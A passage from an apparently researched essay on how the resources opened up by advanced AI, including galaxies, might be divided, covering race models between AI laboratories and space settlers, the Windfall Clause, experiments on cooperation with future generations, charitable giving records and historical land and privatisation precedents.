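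Nobody has measured these effects. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into making AI more capable, then sets the strength of competition in the model to produce that share. The figures of 18 months and 75 per cent are judgements from *AI 2040*. Still, the model suggests that dividing the gains could not fully solve the problem, because even with no prize, each laboratory would go somewhat too fast when others bear part of the risk.

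Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published all its discoveries as soon as it made them. Every laboratory would then learn how to do what its rivals do, so none could get ahead. This is consistent with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because the teams in that model learn only how capable their rivals are. Real laboratories, however, publish late and keep some of their work private.

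Slower progress is safer in Gan's model mainly because researchers have more time to learn about safety before AI reaches each new level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that fierce competition pulls people and AI away from safety work. Timing may also matter for an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms pause while their AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle, but race once it is far beyond that point.

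Sharing the prize would help less if the contestants wanted superiority more than resources. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a contest between countries in which relative capability matters more than safety. Each country cuts safety to the minimum because it fears domination by the other. Dividing the galaxies equally wouldn't remove that fear unless the agreement also prevented either country from using its AI against the other.

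### The race to multiply

Giving each person an equal share would reward a group for growing. Suppose two groups of 100 people divide all resources equally per person, and each group can add 50 members who share its ideals by using 5 per cent of the total. The table gives the percentage of the total each group has after subtracting anything it used to grow.

| | B adds nobody | B adds 50 |
|---|---|---|
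| A adds nobody | A 50, B 50 | A 40, B 55 |
| A adds 50 | A 55, B 40 | A 45, B 45 |

If only one group grows, it has 150 of the 250 people and is entitled to 60 per cent of the resources. The growth uses up 5 percentage points of that, leaving it with 55 per cent. Each group does better by growing, whatever the other does, but if both grow, both end up with less than if neither had, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

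This temptation depends on what the members want. Each person has 0.5 per cent of the total before anyone multiplies, but if one group grows alone, each of its members has only 0.37 per cent. Someone who cared only about her own share would therefore vote against growth. The race appeals to people who count a galaxy as a gain if anyone with their ideals owns it, as many utilitarians, nationalists and religious people might. It also appeals to an owner who expects to control the shares of the minds he creates.

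Responding to this problem in 2024, Kosoy thought that the singularity would come too soon for multiplication to matter much, and that if it did matter, present people could agree on a cooperative strategy.

Her first reply is fairly strong for ordinary births, because a group that wanted to grow by half in a few years would need an extraordinary number of children. It is weaker for persuasion, since a movement can recruit members much faster than parents can have children. A delay would also weaken the reply. The AI Futures Project's scenario postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would make the race to own the AI safer but give groups ten more years to grow.

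Digital copying removes the time limit almost completely. If every digital mind could copy itself once a day, one mind would have more than 8 billion copies after 33 days, given enough computers. Nor would cheaper copying make the race less wasteful. Suppose *N* groups start with almost no members, divide everything by head, and pay a cost *k* for each member they add. If the total number of members is *M*, a group with *m* of them receives

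*m*/*M* − *k* × *m*

Each group adds members until another one costs more than it brings in. When all the groups are the same size, this happens at

*M* = (*N* − 1) / (*N* × *k*)

so together they spend *k* × *M*, or (*N* − 1)/*N* of everything there is to divide. Two groups spend half of it and ten groups spend 90 per cent. If copying became a thousand times cheaper, the groups would make a thousand times as many copies and spend just as much. A utilitarian might not call this waste if the copies had good lives, but the race rewards numbers and gives nobody a reason to make those lives good.

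Kosoy's second reply is therefore the important one. An agreement not to add members would leave each of the two original groups with 50 instead of 45. A group that broke it would gain 5, so any certain penalty above 5 would deter it. But enforcing the agreement would require detecting copies running secretly on distant computers. Changing the rule for newcomers could make the agreement easier to keep.

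| Rule for newcomers | A's total if only A adds 50 | What newcomers get | How a group could still gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all | 55 | A full share | Add more people |
| A cut-off date that has already passed | 45 | Whatever owners give them | Win over people already on the list |
| All copies of a person count as one claimant | 45 with copies, 55 with children | Copies divide one share | Create minds just different enough to count separately |
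| Creators provide the shares | 45 | Part of their creators' shares | Add voters, if newcomers can vote on taxes or property |

The simplest remedy is a cut-off date that has already passed when people learn of it, since a future deadline would start a rush. Counting copies as one claimant addresses the fastest kind of growth in claimants, but not births.

Of the three rules, making creators provide for newcomers seems the best for dividing ownership, because it removes the reward for multiplying and still gives newcomers something. It doesn't solve the problem for votes, because a group that doubled its membership could double its votes and use them to change the rule.

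### The race to reach space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who spread from star to star by probe. He assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first probe to land there owns it. He also assumes that the settlers have varied aims and that they spread for long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 probes and one in 500 survives to found another colony. The colony will have two successors on average, which is more than it needs to replace itself. Its settlers could spend the surplus on faster probes or launch sooner, and anyone who did would pull ahead of the rest. The frontier stops accelerating only when no surplus remains. If *x* is the distance between one colony and the next, and *T* the time between them, the winning strategy is to

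maximise *x*/*T*, while leaving on average at least one successor

Great growth at each star on the frontier is therefore matched by great losses between stars, and only one of each colony's probes survives to found a new colony. An owner who spent half her star's energy on happy lives would fall behind neighbours who spent it all on probes. Hanson expects few settlers and large amounts of unused resources far behind the frontier, because stragglers would hurry to catch up. This outcome would be terrible by both Hubinger's and Kosoy's standards, because neither later people nor most present people would get the galaxies, and settlers who mainly wanted to expand would use up much of the galaxies' value.

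The physics of fast travel would also give racers more reason to use more energy than to leave early, since a group could launch a million years late and still win by travelling faster. Leaving aside the expansion of space, a probe travelling at 98 per cent of the speed of light would take 1,020 million years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. Compared with that probe, one travelling at 99 per cent would arrive 10 million years sooner but need 51 per cent more kinetic energy, and one travelling at 99.9 per cent would arrive 19 million years sooner but need 5.3 times as much.

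Hanson's result depends on many short journeys, which give the fastest settlers many generations to outrun the others. *Space races* notes that long-range settlement would involve fewer generations and limited resources, so competition might lead to different strategies. *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* reports an earlier argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, most of the important launches could take place where one authority could supervise them. Hanson (2008) also wrote that settlers' behaviour would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial era.

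Supervision would have to start before the first launch. If a probe left without permission at 98 per cent of the speed of light, a pursuer that left a year later at 99 per cent would catch it in about a century, but no pursuer could catch a probe that already travelled as fast as technology allowed. Punishment would also come too late, as Forethought illustrates with a trade between Earth and the Andromeda galaxy. A buyer on Earth might keep the bargain for 2 million years before learning that the other party had cheated.

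Forethought proposes to prevent Hanson's race by putting an AI guard on every probe. Each guard would block launches that broke agreed limits on wasting resources. It would also have to watch large factories and any new superintelligence in its star system, since either might overpower it. Guards could receive new rules from Earth, for example after a vote, but those in distant galaxies would get them millions of years later.

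It is uncertain how much waste the guards would prevent, because nobody knows whether settlers could turn most of a star's energy into faster or more numerous probes. Guards of different designs would be less likely to fail all at once, but each extra design makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw. Forethought suggests that the guards might switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of contact. Aggressors could no longer reach their neighbours by then, but with the guards off, nothing would stop an owner from tormenting the minds in his own galaxy.

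### Promises to share the gains

Companies would gain less from owning the AI if they promised beforehand to share the profits. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies commit to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. They were mainly concerned with fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice* and found that it could also make the race safer.

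The effect depends on how much companies value the donations. Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 0.5, and each values the donations half as much as keeping the money. The formulas then give:

| Part of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff for each company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 0.08 |
| Half | 75% | 0.13 |
| All | 0% | 0.50 |

Each company does six times as well by pledging everything, because without a pledge the race usually ends in disaster. Bova and colleagues find that companies have most to gain from joining when competition is most dangerous. The clause could be written to take effect only once every company has signed, so that none benefits from the others' pledges without making its own.

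If companies placed no value on the donations, the clause wouldn't make them any safer. Losing would be as bad as before, so they would still have every reason to race. The causes therefore have to appeal to the competitors. A fund for filling galaxies with happy minds might ease a race between utilitarians but would do little to ease one between people who cared only about those already alive. Equal payments to everyone alive, or a moral public good that both sides valued, would probably work better.

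The winner would also have to keep the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues show that companies still in the race would rarely want to withdraw on learning who was ahead, but their result does not cover a company that has already won. OpenAI's old cap on its investors' returns was a similar promise by a single company, and it came into doubt when OpenAI decided to restructure.

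Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks growth could reduce the temptation. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* he considers two parties who each hold half of all resources and expect the total to grow a thousandfold. If the value of resources rises with their logarithm, each party gains ln(1,000), or about 6.9, from an equal split of the new total. A party that takes 90 per cent gains ln(1,800), or about 7.5, which is only 9 per cent more.

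A small risk of conflict would then make greed unattractive. If a failed grab left a party with its original resources, the grab would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below 8 per cent. If failure caused a war, the limit would be lower still. With linear returns, the same grab would be worthwhile if the chance of failure were below 44 per cent. Drexler's argument is thus strongest for people who would be satisfied with a small share anyway. He expects great wealth to ease rivalry over status only partly, and he thinks the desire for power over others would remain a problem. He is more hopeful about security, because he thinks one party's resources need not threaten another even if the division is unequal.

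Agreements to avoid a race have to be made before people know who will win. The space governance supplement to *AI 2040* warns that if people expect a division by bargaining power, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes agreements to share power among the problems that people can't leave for a superintelligence to solve. Hubinger's advice to ask the AI may be good once the AI exists, but it gives rivals no guarantee while they are still racing to build it.

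In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman doubts that shared fear is enough for a bargain between the United States and China. The two countries would also have to settle who keeps the technological lead, who inspects military sites, and how to distribute the gains after a slowdown. *AI 2040* makes its agreement attractive to China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks those concessions could cause the deal to fail.

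### What governments and laboratories have agreed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but contains no penalties or speed limit. Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race, since each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster. Safety audits also wouldn't divide the winner's profits.

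The first article of the Outer Space Treaty says that countries should explore and use space in the interests of all countries, but The Space Review reports that countries disagree on what this requires. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on space mining. A country that expected to arrive first could accept the treaty's principle and still claim that its mines served everyone.

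## What experiments, surveys and giving records show about care for later people

Governments and companies could share the gains from AI fairly among everyone alive and still leave nothing for later people. How likely this is depends on how people treat their successors when nobody forces them to be generous. Economists and psychologists have studied this with surveys and with games played for small sums of money. Donation records show what people do with larger sums.

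### A pool that each group leaves to the next

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, recruited Americans online to play in groups of five. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled to 100 for the next group. If it took more, the pool stayed empty for every later group. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

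Players received 50 cents for taking part and up to a dollar more, depending on how much they took. A player who took 10 units instead of 20 therefore gave up about 50 cents. Nobody in her own group gained from this, and the people who did gain could never repay her. But restraint was much better for the players as a whole. If every group took 50 units, the groups would get an average of

50 / (1 − 0.8) = 250 units

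between them, compared with 100 if the first group emptied the pool.

Hauser and colleagues found that 68 per cent of players were willing to make the sacrifice, taking 10 units or fewer. But only four of the 18 games that continued to a second group still had a full pool by then. Two pools lasted until the third group and none until the fourth. Most groups that emptied the pool did so because a minority took more than 10 units.

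Most groups can fail even when most players show restraint. If each player has a 68 per cent chance of showing restraint, all five do so only 15 per cent of the time (0.68⁵ ≈ 0.15). The real groups did slightly better, at 22 per cent. A group could survive one greedy member if others took less than 10 units to make up for it.

In another version, the five members voted on how much each would take, and everyone received the median proposal. Three people who proposed 10 units could thus overrule two who proposed 20. All 20 pools stayed full until their games ended.

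The vote helped in two ways. First, even if only 68 per cent of voters favoured restraint, they would be the majority in 81 per cent of groups. Second, people became more willing to hold back, perhaps because they no longer feared that someone else would make their sacrifice pointless. The proportion who favoured restraint rose to 88 per cent, enough for a majority in almost 99 per cent of groups.

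Voting rarely preserved the pool unless it bound everyone. In a third version, three members voted while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues then simulated 15 successive groups by drawing at random from players' real decisions. Only 1.5 per cent of pools survived when the vote bound three members, against 84 per cent when it bound all five.

They also tested voting under harsher conditions. When they cut by 10 percentage points the chance that another group would follow, pools became 4.6 percentage points less likely to survive. When they lowered the limit by 10 units, so that voters had to give up more to preserve the pool, pools became 14.6 percentage points less likely to survive. Voters thus responded more to how much they had to give up than to doubts about whether anyone would come after them.

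A reserve of unclaimed galaxies would resemble the pool, since a few people who broke the rules could seize what everyone else had left alone. Most present people might want to save the reserve for later people and still fail unless something like the AI guards enforced their decision. The game is less like a world where the galaxies already have separate owners, because an owner who uses up her own galaxy does not use up her neighbour's.

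### Repeats and variations

FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one repeat of the experiment, from 2018, and classes it as successful. The repeat was part of a project that repeated 21 social science experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals on average, according to LaLIST's *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018).

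In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) tested larger stakes in a laboratory. Each member of a three-person group received €10 and could put any part of it into a group account. If the account reached €15, the next group got its money. Otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Most people contributed as though they wanted the next group to be paid, but only 5 of 17 first groups reached the target.

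Lohse and Waichman then let people pay to reduce the earnings of other members of their group by up to €6 each. The prospect of punishment helped, even though a selfish player would never spend money on punishing others. Ten of 18 first groups reached the target, and three of the 18 sequences reached the fourth and last group, which none had done before. Punishment among equals worked less well than a binding vote had in the online game. It would probably work even less well between galaxies, where owners might not learn of an offence for millions of years.

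In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) used the original game again with a stricter limit of 40 units. Some players knew the limit, and others knew only that it was between 30 and 50.

| Experiment | Change to the rules | First groups that left enough without the change | First groups that left enough with it |
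|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Binding vote | 4 of 18 | All |
| Lohse and Waichman | Members can punish one another | 5 of 17 | 10 of 18 |
| Balmford and colleagues, known limit | Binding vote | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the limit made little difference. With voting, 85 per cent of pools over all generations refilled when players were unsure of the limit, and 88 per cent when they knew it. Without voting, the figures were 23 and 17 per cent. Each version had only ten pools, so these small differences mean little.

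Balmford and colleagues also simulated applying the voting rule to choices people had made without a vote. When players knew the limit, this raised the proportion of pools that refilled from 19 to 33 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in simulations based on real votes. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing differently because there was a vote. When players were unsure of the limit, the rule itself accounted for more of the improvement.

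### People who decide alone

Members of all these groups had to care about later people and also trust one another. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*. In their game, a generation had 60 units and had to leave at least 30. In one version, three people separately decided how much to take, up to 20 units each. In the other, one person decided for the whole generation.

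Of 137 people who decided alone, 97.8 per cent left enough for those after them when they were first in line, but only 69.9 per cent of the 123 people who decided in threes took 10 units or fewer. At these rates, the resource would last an average of 4.7 generations out of five when people decided alone and 1.7 when they decided in threes. When Bayle and colleagues simulated groups from people's actual choices, resources lasted longer than these averages, because some people took much less than their share and made up for others who took too much.

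This experiment supports Kosoy's side more than any other here. Under equal shares, each owner would decide alone about her own galaxies, and a generous owner wouldn't have to worry that someone else would undo her gift. The few who kept everything would also do less damage than in the game, where one greedy person could ruin the pool for everyone. If 2 per cent of owners gave nothing, later people would lose 2 per cent of the endowment.

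But leaving enough for the next generation was easier for lone deciders in one respect, because they could then keep 30 units, while three people who shared equally kept 10 each. If each unit was worth the same in both versions, some of the difference might arise because lone deciders had more left for themselves. The study is a preprint, and other researchers have yet to repeat its comparison.

Players in the pool games also left money for people who would decide for themselves how to use it. The results therefore don't show how many owners would support the people they created while keeping power over them.

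### Someone who speaks for later people

Someone alive today can represent later people in discussions about their future. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Negotiating with the future*, with Japanese students in groups of three. Each group discussed two options for up to ten minutes and decided how to split the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which lowered each of the next group's options by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave those options unchanged.

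If five groups in a row took the larger amount, they would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in total. If all five took the smaller amount, they would receive 13,500 in total. Taking the smaller amount cost each student 300 yen on average, then about $3.

In seven of the twelve chains of groups, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate for later groups. This representative still received a share of the present group's money, so restraint cost her as much as it cost the others. Of the groups with a representative, 60 per cent (21 of 35) chose restraint, compared with 28 per cent (7 of 25) of those without one.

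The representatives voiced their own opinions and also persuaded others. Among ordinary members, 54 per cent ended up in favour of restraint when a representative was present, compared with 28 per cent when there was none. Of the 33 representatives whose final opinions were clear, 10 preferred to take the larger amount, against the interests of the people they spoke for.

A representative seemed to help most in groups where at least one member had less general concern for others, which Kamijo and colleagues measured with a questionnaire. Of these groups, 13 of 21 with a representative chose restraint, compared with none of the 9 without one. Where all three members cared about others, 8 of 14 groups with a representative chose restraint, compared with 7 of 16 without one.

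The numbers are small, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had done, so the results are weaker evidence than 60 independent decisions would be. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students might feel pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that participants could see their successors in the waiting room. One representative in a group of three might also have more influence than one among billions. Even so, the experiment suggests that people who write the rules for dividing the galaxies might leave more for later people if some of them were assigned to speak for those people.

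### Care for some later people more than others

Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, used the same choice between 3,600 and 2,700 points in a much larger experiment, in which 1,393 people decided individually. The researchers first divided participants into two groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then told some of them which group their successors would belong to.

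| What participants knew about their successors | Chose to leave more for them |
|---|---|
| They would belong to the participant's own group | 58% |
| Nothing about their group | 49% |
| They would belong to the other group | 41% |

A difference of 17 percentage points is large for groups based only on taste in paintings. The sacrifice was small, since 900 points were worth 45 pence and only a tenth of participants were paid according to their decision. In a second study, Imada and colleagues asked 1,781 Japanese people to imagine the same choice with Japanese or Chinese successors, and participants were again more generous towards their own group. The researchers registered their predictions for both studies before collecting the data.

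Imada and colleagues found that people who expected successors from their own group felt more responsible for them, which helped to explain why they left more. This is a reason to worry about how much people would leave to digital minds. If people give less to strangers who like a different painter, they might give much less to minds without human bodies or ancestors. But an owner who designed a digital mind might think of it as her child. None of the experiments involved digital successors, so we don't know whether people would leave them more or less.

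It also matters whether people expect to be around later. In a game run by Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (*Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, 2021), some players had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the resource themselves in the next generation. This made them more careful with it, except when they also heard recordings of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect that the sound made the group seem larger and so led players to think they and their descendants were less likely to benefit.

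*Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes a related laboratory result by Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues, who found that people have more trouble avoiding harm to the future when generations replace one another than when the same people keep making the decisions indefinitely. If present people lived for centuries, they might therefore look after the galaxies better. But an owner who preserves a galaxy for her own later use isn't necessarily providing for anyone else.

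The games are good evidence that many people will give up a little money for strangers who come after them, and that rules strongly affect whether this does any good. They are weaker evidence about whether present people would create anyone to receive a galaxy, because the successors in the games were real people whom the researchers had recruited or planned to recruit. Restraint often cost players a large part of what they could have earned in the game, such as 25 per cent in the experiment by Imada and colleagues and 70 per cent when Hauser and colleagues lowered the limit to 30 units. But the sums were trivial compared with the players' ordinary income, and no player had more than she could ever use.

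### Surveys about future lives and extinction

In 1994 Maureen Cropper and her colleagues published a survey of about 3,000 American households on how much people value future lives. Respondents chose between two government programmes that cost the same. One would save people from pollution now, and the other would save a larger number many years later. By varying the numbers, the researchers could estimate how many lives saved in the future a respondent considered as good as one saved now.

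The median respondent thought that saving one person now was as good as saving 6 people in 25 years or 45 people in a century. This is the same as discounting lives by 7.4 per cent a year over 25 years and by 3.9 per cent a year over a century:

6^(1/25) ≈ 1.074 and 45^(1/100) ≈ 1.039

The survey gives little reason to apply even the lower discount rate over a thousand years, since the rate fell as the delay grew. At that rate, one life today would count for more than 10¹⁶ lives a thousand years from now, and even the vast populations that the galaxies could support would seem unimportant. Some respondents also said that society would probably find another way to save people in the future. That is a reason to spend money on present pollution victims first, but not to value future lives less, and it wouldn't justify the present generation keeping galaxies that nobody can replace.

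The answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In 2003, Shane Frederick compared several ways of asking and found that some produced a strong preference for present lives and others almost none. People may not have a settled view until someone asks them. A vote on the endowment could therefore depend heavily on the ballot's wording.

In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how bad people consider extinction. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants judged whether the first and second outcomes differed more in badness, or the second and third. Someone who cares mainly about the lives that could follow should choose the second and third, because only extinction prevents all those lives.

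Only about 23 per cent of people who received no further information chose the last step, compared with about 77 per cent of those asked to suppose that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future. Most people evidently don't think of future generations first when they imagine a disaster, but many give them great weight once somebody describes what would be lost. This fits Kamijo's finding that one person speaking up for later people can change a group's decision.

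Polls about the gains from AI have mostly concerned people alive now. In a 2017 survey of about 3,300 American adults by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 per cent supported a universal basic income for people who lost their jobs because of AI, and 52 per cent opposed it. Opinions may have changed a great deal since then as AI has improved. The question also concerned help for workers who had lost their jobs, which is different from giving everyone an equal claim to new wealth. We couldn't infer from support for either policy how people would vote on a share for those born later.

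People answering a survey don't have to give anything up, so their answers can overstate their generosity. The answers can also understate it, because someone who has never thought about life a thousand years from now might care more after a few hours of reflection or a conversation with a good AI adviser.

### What people give away

*Giving USA*, an annual survey of donations, estimates that Americans gave nearly $600 billion to charity in 2024, or about 2 per cent of the country's economic output. That share has changed little in decades. About two-thirds of the money came from living individuals, and most of the rest came from foundations, bequests and companies. Religion received about a quarter of the total, and international causes about 6 per cent.

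If owners gave away galaxies in the same proportions, they would give away 2 per cent of the endowment, and 6 per cent of that would go to distant people:

0.02 × 0.06 × 20 billion galaxies = 24 million galaxies

Less than 0.2 per cent of the galaxies could support an enormous number of later people, leaving the rest for other uses. Utilitarians and people who worry about neglect could draw opposite conclusions from this figure. It is only an illustration, since distant people alive today aren't later people, and there is no standard category for donations to the far future. Donations to climate work or medical research can help people for centuries even if the donors were mainly thinking of their own children.

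Donation records also leave out inheritance, which may be the main way people provide for later generations. Parents often leave most of their wealth to their children and little or nothing to charity. If they passed on galaxies the same way, some later people would be very rich, but a person without a wealthy ancestor could get nothing.

Billionaires come closest to owning more than they could ever use. In 2010, Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The pledge isn't legally binding, and signatories choose their own causes. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, an American think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, examined the 57 Americans who had signed in the first year. It found that 32 were still billionaires and that their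 combined wealth had more than doubled after inflation. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half.

This doesn't prove that the others have broken their promises, because they can still give the money in their wills. Their shares may have risen in value faster than they could find good projects to fund, and some may want to keep control of their companies. But the record weakens the hope that people will automatically give away wealth they can't use. An owner who didn't expect to die wouldn't plan to leave the money in a will, and could postpone giving it forever.

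Some founders of AI companies have made similar promises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Much of that wealth is in company shares, and pledged shares help nobody until the owner transfers or sells them. If a founder's shares became a claim on galaxies, 80 per cent of that claim could be worth far more to later people than any donation so far, but only if the pledge still applied and the founder chose to give to later people.

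## How earlier unclaimed resources and windfalls were divided

Governments have several times had to decide who would first own something valuable, such as newly found land, state factories or oil money, whereas pledges and bequests concern wealth that already has an owner. The governments' decisions resemble some of the rules proposed for dividing the galaxies.

### A treaty between the two strongest claimants

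Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. That year Pope Alexander VI granted Castile the newly found lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands, unless a Christian prince already ruled them. Portugal objected, and on 7 June 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands.

Neither side knew what it was dividing. Columbus thought he had reached Asia, and Europeans had no maps of the Americas. The treaty, extracted in the University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*, covered lands already found "or to be found", and each crown was to keep its share "forever". The new line gave Portugal a claim to a long strip of the Brazilian coast, which, as *Tordesillas, Treaty of (1494)* notes, Europeans discovered only later. Sailors had no reliable way to measure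 longitude at sea, so nobody could say exactly where the line ran. On the other side of the world, both crowns claimed the Spice Islands until Spain sold its claim to Portugal in 1529 for 350,000 ducats.

The division of newly discovered lands between Spain and Portugal reflected their bargaining power. World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* says that Spain had the potential riches of the Americas, Portugal had the stronger navy, and neither considered the people who lived there or their borders. Other European rulers had no part in the agreement either. Guampedia's *First international treaty* recounts that Francis I of France demanded to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him. France, England and the Netherlands later took land on both sides of the treaty line.

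Two powers can therefore agree quickly to divide something they don't understand, but the agreement may fail against outsiders who have their own ships. If the United States and China divided the galaxies this way, countries without advanced AI would be in a weaker position than France was, and AI guards could stop them from sending any ships.

### Land for whoever arrived first

The Homestead Act of 1862 let the head of an American family claim up to 160 acres of federal land and own it after living on and farming it for five years. Buyers could get similar land at once for $1.25 an acre. By 1976 the government had given about 10 per cent of the country's land to 1.6 million people, according to Raz (2019).

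Anderson and Hill (1981), in *Establishing Property Rights in Energy*, argue that giving land away to homesteaders can waste as much as leaving it unowned. If a farm is worth $1,000, people will spend up to $1,000 to get it. In an auction, that money would go to the government, which could use it for something else, but homesteaders had to spend theirs on meeting the conditions for getting the land. Some planted trees where trees weren't wanted or ploughed land better suited to grazing. The plots were often too small to farm efficiently.

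Settlers who arrived before the government often formed claims clubs, which registered each member's land and settled disputes. The clubs generally set no limit on acreage and required no unnecessary improvements. Anderson and Hill argue that the clubs avoided such rules because their members owned the land and so gained from any saving, whereas the officials who wrote the homestead rules did not.

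Anderson and Hill argued in 1990 that people who can own land only by arriving first will settle it before it is worth farming. Suppose a farm would lose $100 a year until a railway arrives in ten years, and would then be worth $1,000. A settler who came with the railway would gain the full $1,000. But a rival could come a year earlier and still gain $900, and another could come a year before that. In the end someone arrives ten years early and loses $1,000 before the railway comes, which cancels the whole gain.

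A race for land wastes less when the racers differ. If one experienced farmer would lose only $60 a year, he could arrive just before the others were willing to, lose about $600 and keep $400. In *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier*, Libecap (2006) uses this point to defend first possession, and adds that the winner may be the person best able to use the land.

The first of six land giveaways in Oklahoma began with a gunshot at noon on 22 April 1889, and settlers raced to claim plots. *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes* (Allen and Leonard, 2019) examines more than 73,000 claims from five rushes and a lottery. People raced faster where the land was better or racing was cheaper, so they used up some of the land's value in getting there first. *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings?* (Allen and Leonard, 2020) uses land and census records to estimate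 the size of the crowds, and finds that accounts from the time greatly exaggerated it.

Allen (2019), in *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire*, replies that the government acted rationally in causing the rush, even though it destroyed part of the land's value. The government had only a weak hold on the West in 1862. Free land and railway grants brought in settlers quickly, which secured federal ownership and made later land sales possible.

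This explanation fits the early years better than the later ones. Allen and Leonard (2024), in *Late Homesteading*, count 1.27 million homesteads in 16 western states, 63 per cent of which date from after 1895. By then nobody was likely to take the West by force. They argue that the remaining threat was legal. The government had taken much of this land from Native American tribes by breaking or rewriting treaties, and the tribes could sue. Once settlers had built farms and towns, a tribe that won in court was unlikely to get the land back. The United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux refused because they wanted the land.

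The frontier was already claimed, and settlement helped make a doubtful claim permanent. A government might have the same reason to send probes to distant galaxies long before it had any use for those galaxies. In a race like Hanson's, settlers might also hurry because they expect a later court or vote to go against them.

The effects of the homestead rules have lasted. *There's No Such Thing As Free Land* finds that places with more homesteading have lower incomes, property values and education today. *Property Right Acquisition and Path Dependence* compares homesteads with land that settlers bought, and finds that homesteading had a lasting negative effect on land use, although both kinds of owner had the same legal rights. Libecap says that faulty first divisions are hard to repair because people invest in them and then resist change. He thinks equal allotments and auctions work best where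 nobody is using the resource yet, and as far as anyone knows, nobody is using the galaxies.

### Equal shares that people could sell

In October 1992 the Russian government began to offer every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, for a fee of 25 roubles, or about 5 cents. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, which the Los Angeles Times (1994) puts at about $32. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), who advised the government, report that people had collected almost 97 per cent of the vouchers, about 144 million of 148 million, by the end of January 1993.

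Holders could use a voucher to buy shares in their own workplace, bid for shares in another company, put it into an investment fund or sell it. At a typical auction, bidders handed in their vouchers and divided the shares on offer in proportion. The average company had about 1,300 employees and sold 22 per cent of its shares for some 5,300 vouchers. For most of the first half of 1993 a voucher cost less than $10, so the price of the whole company was at most

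5,300 × $10 / 0.22 ≈ $241,000

or about $185 per employee. Boycko and colleagues calculated that, at such prices, all of Russian industry was worth $5 billion to $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. The price of vouchers rose and fell with President Yeltsin's political fortunes. It roughly doubled after he won a referendum in April 1993, and passed $20 by November, after he had dissolved parliament.

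Many Russians sold their privatization vouchers for about $7, according to dekoder, a German website on Russia. People who think owners should not be allowed to sell their galaxies cite these sales as a warning, and some claim that most Russians sold their vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out on Voucher Privatization* reports that only 30 per cent sold them for cash, while about 46 per cent invested them. Buyers could assemble large blocks on exchanges, the biggest of which traded 60,000 to 100,000 vouchers a day. About 500 investment funds collected 23.2 per cent of all vouchers, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, and the five largest held about 27 per cent of those.

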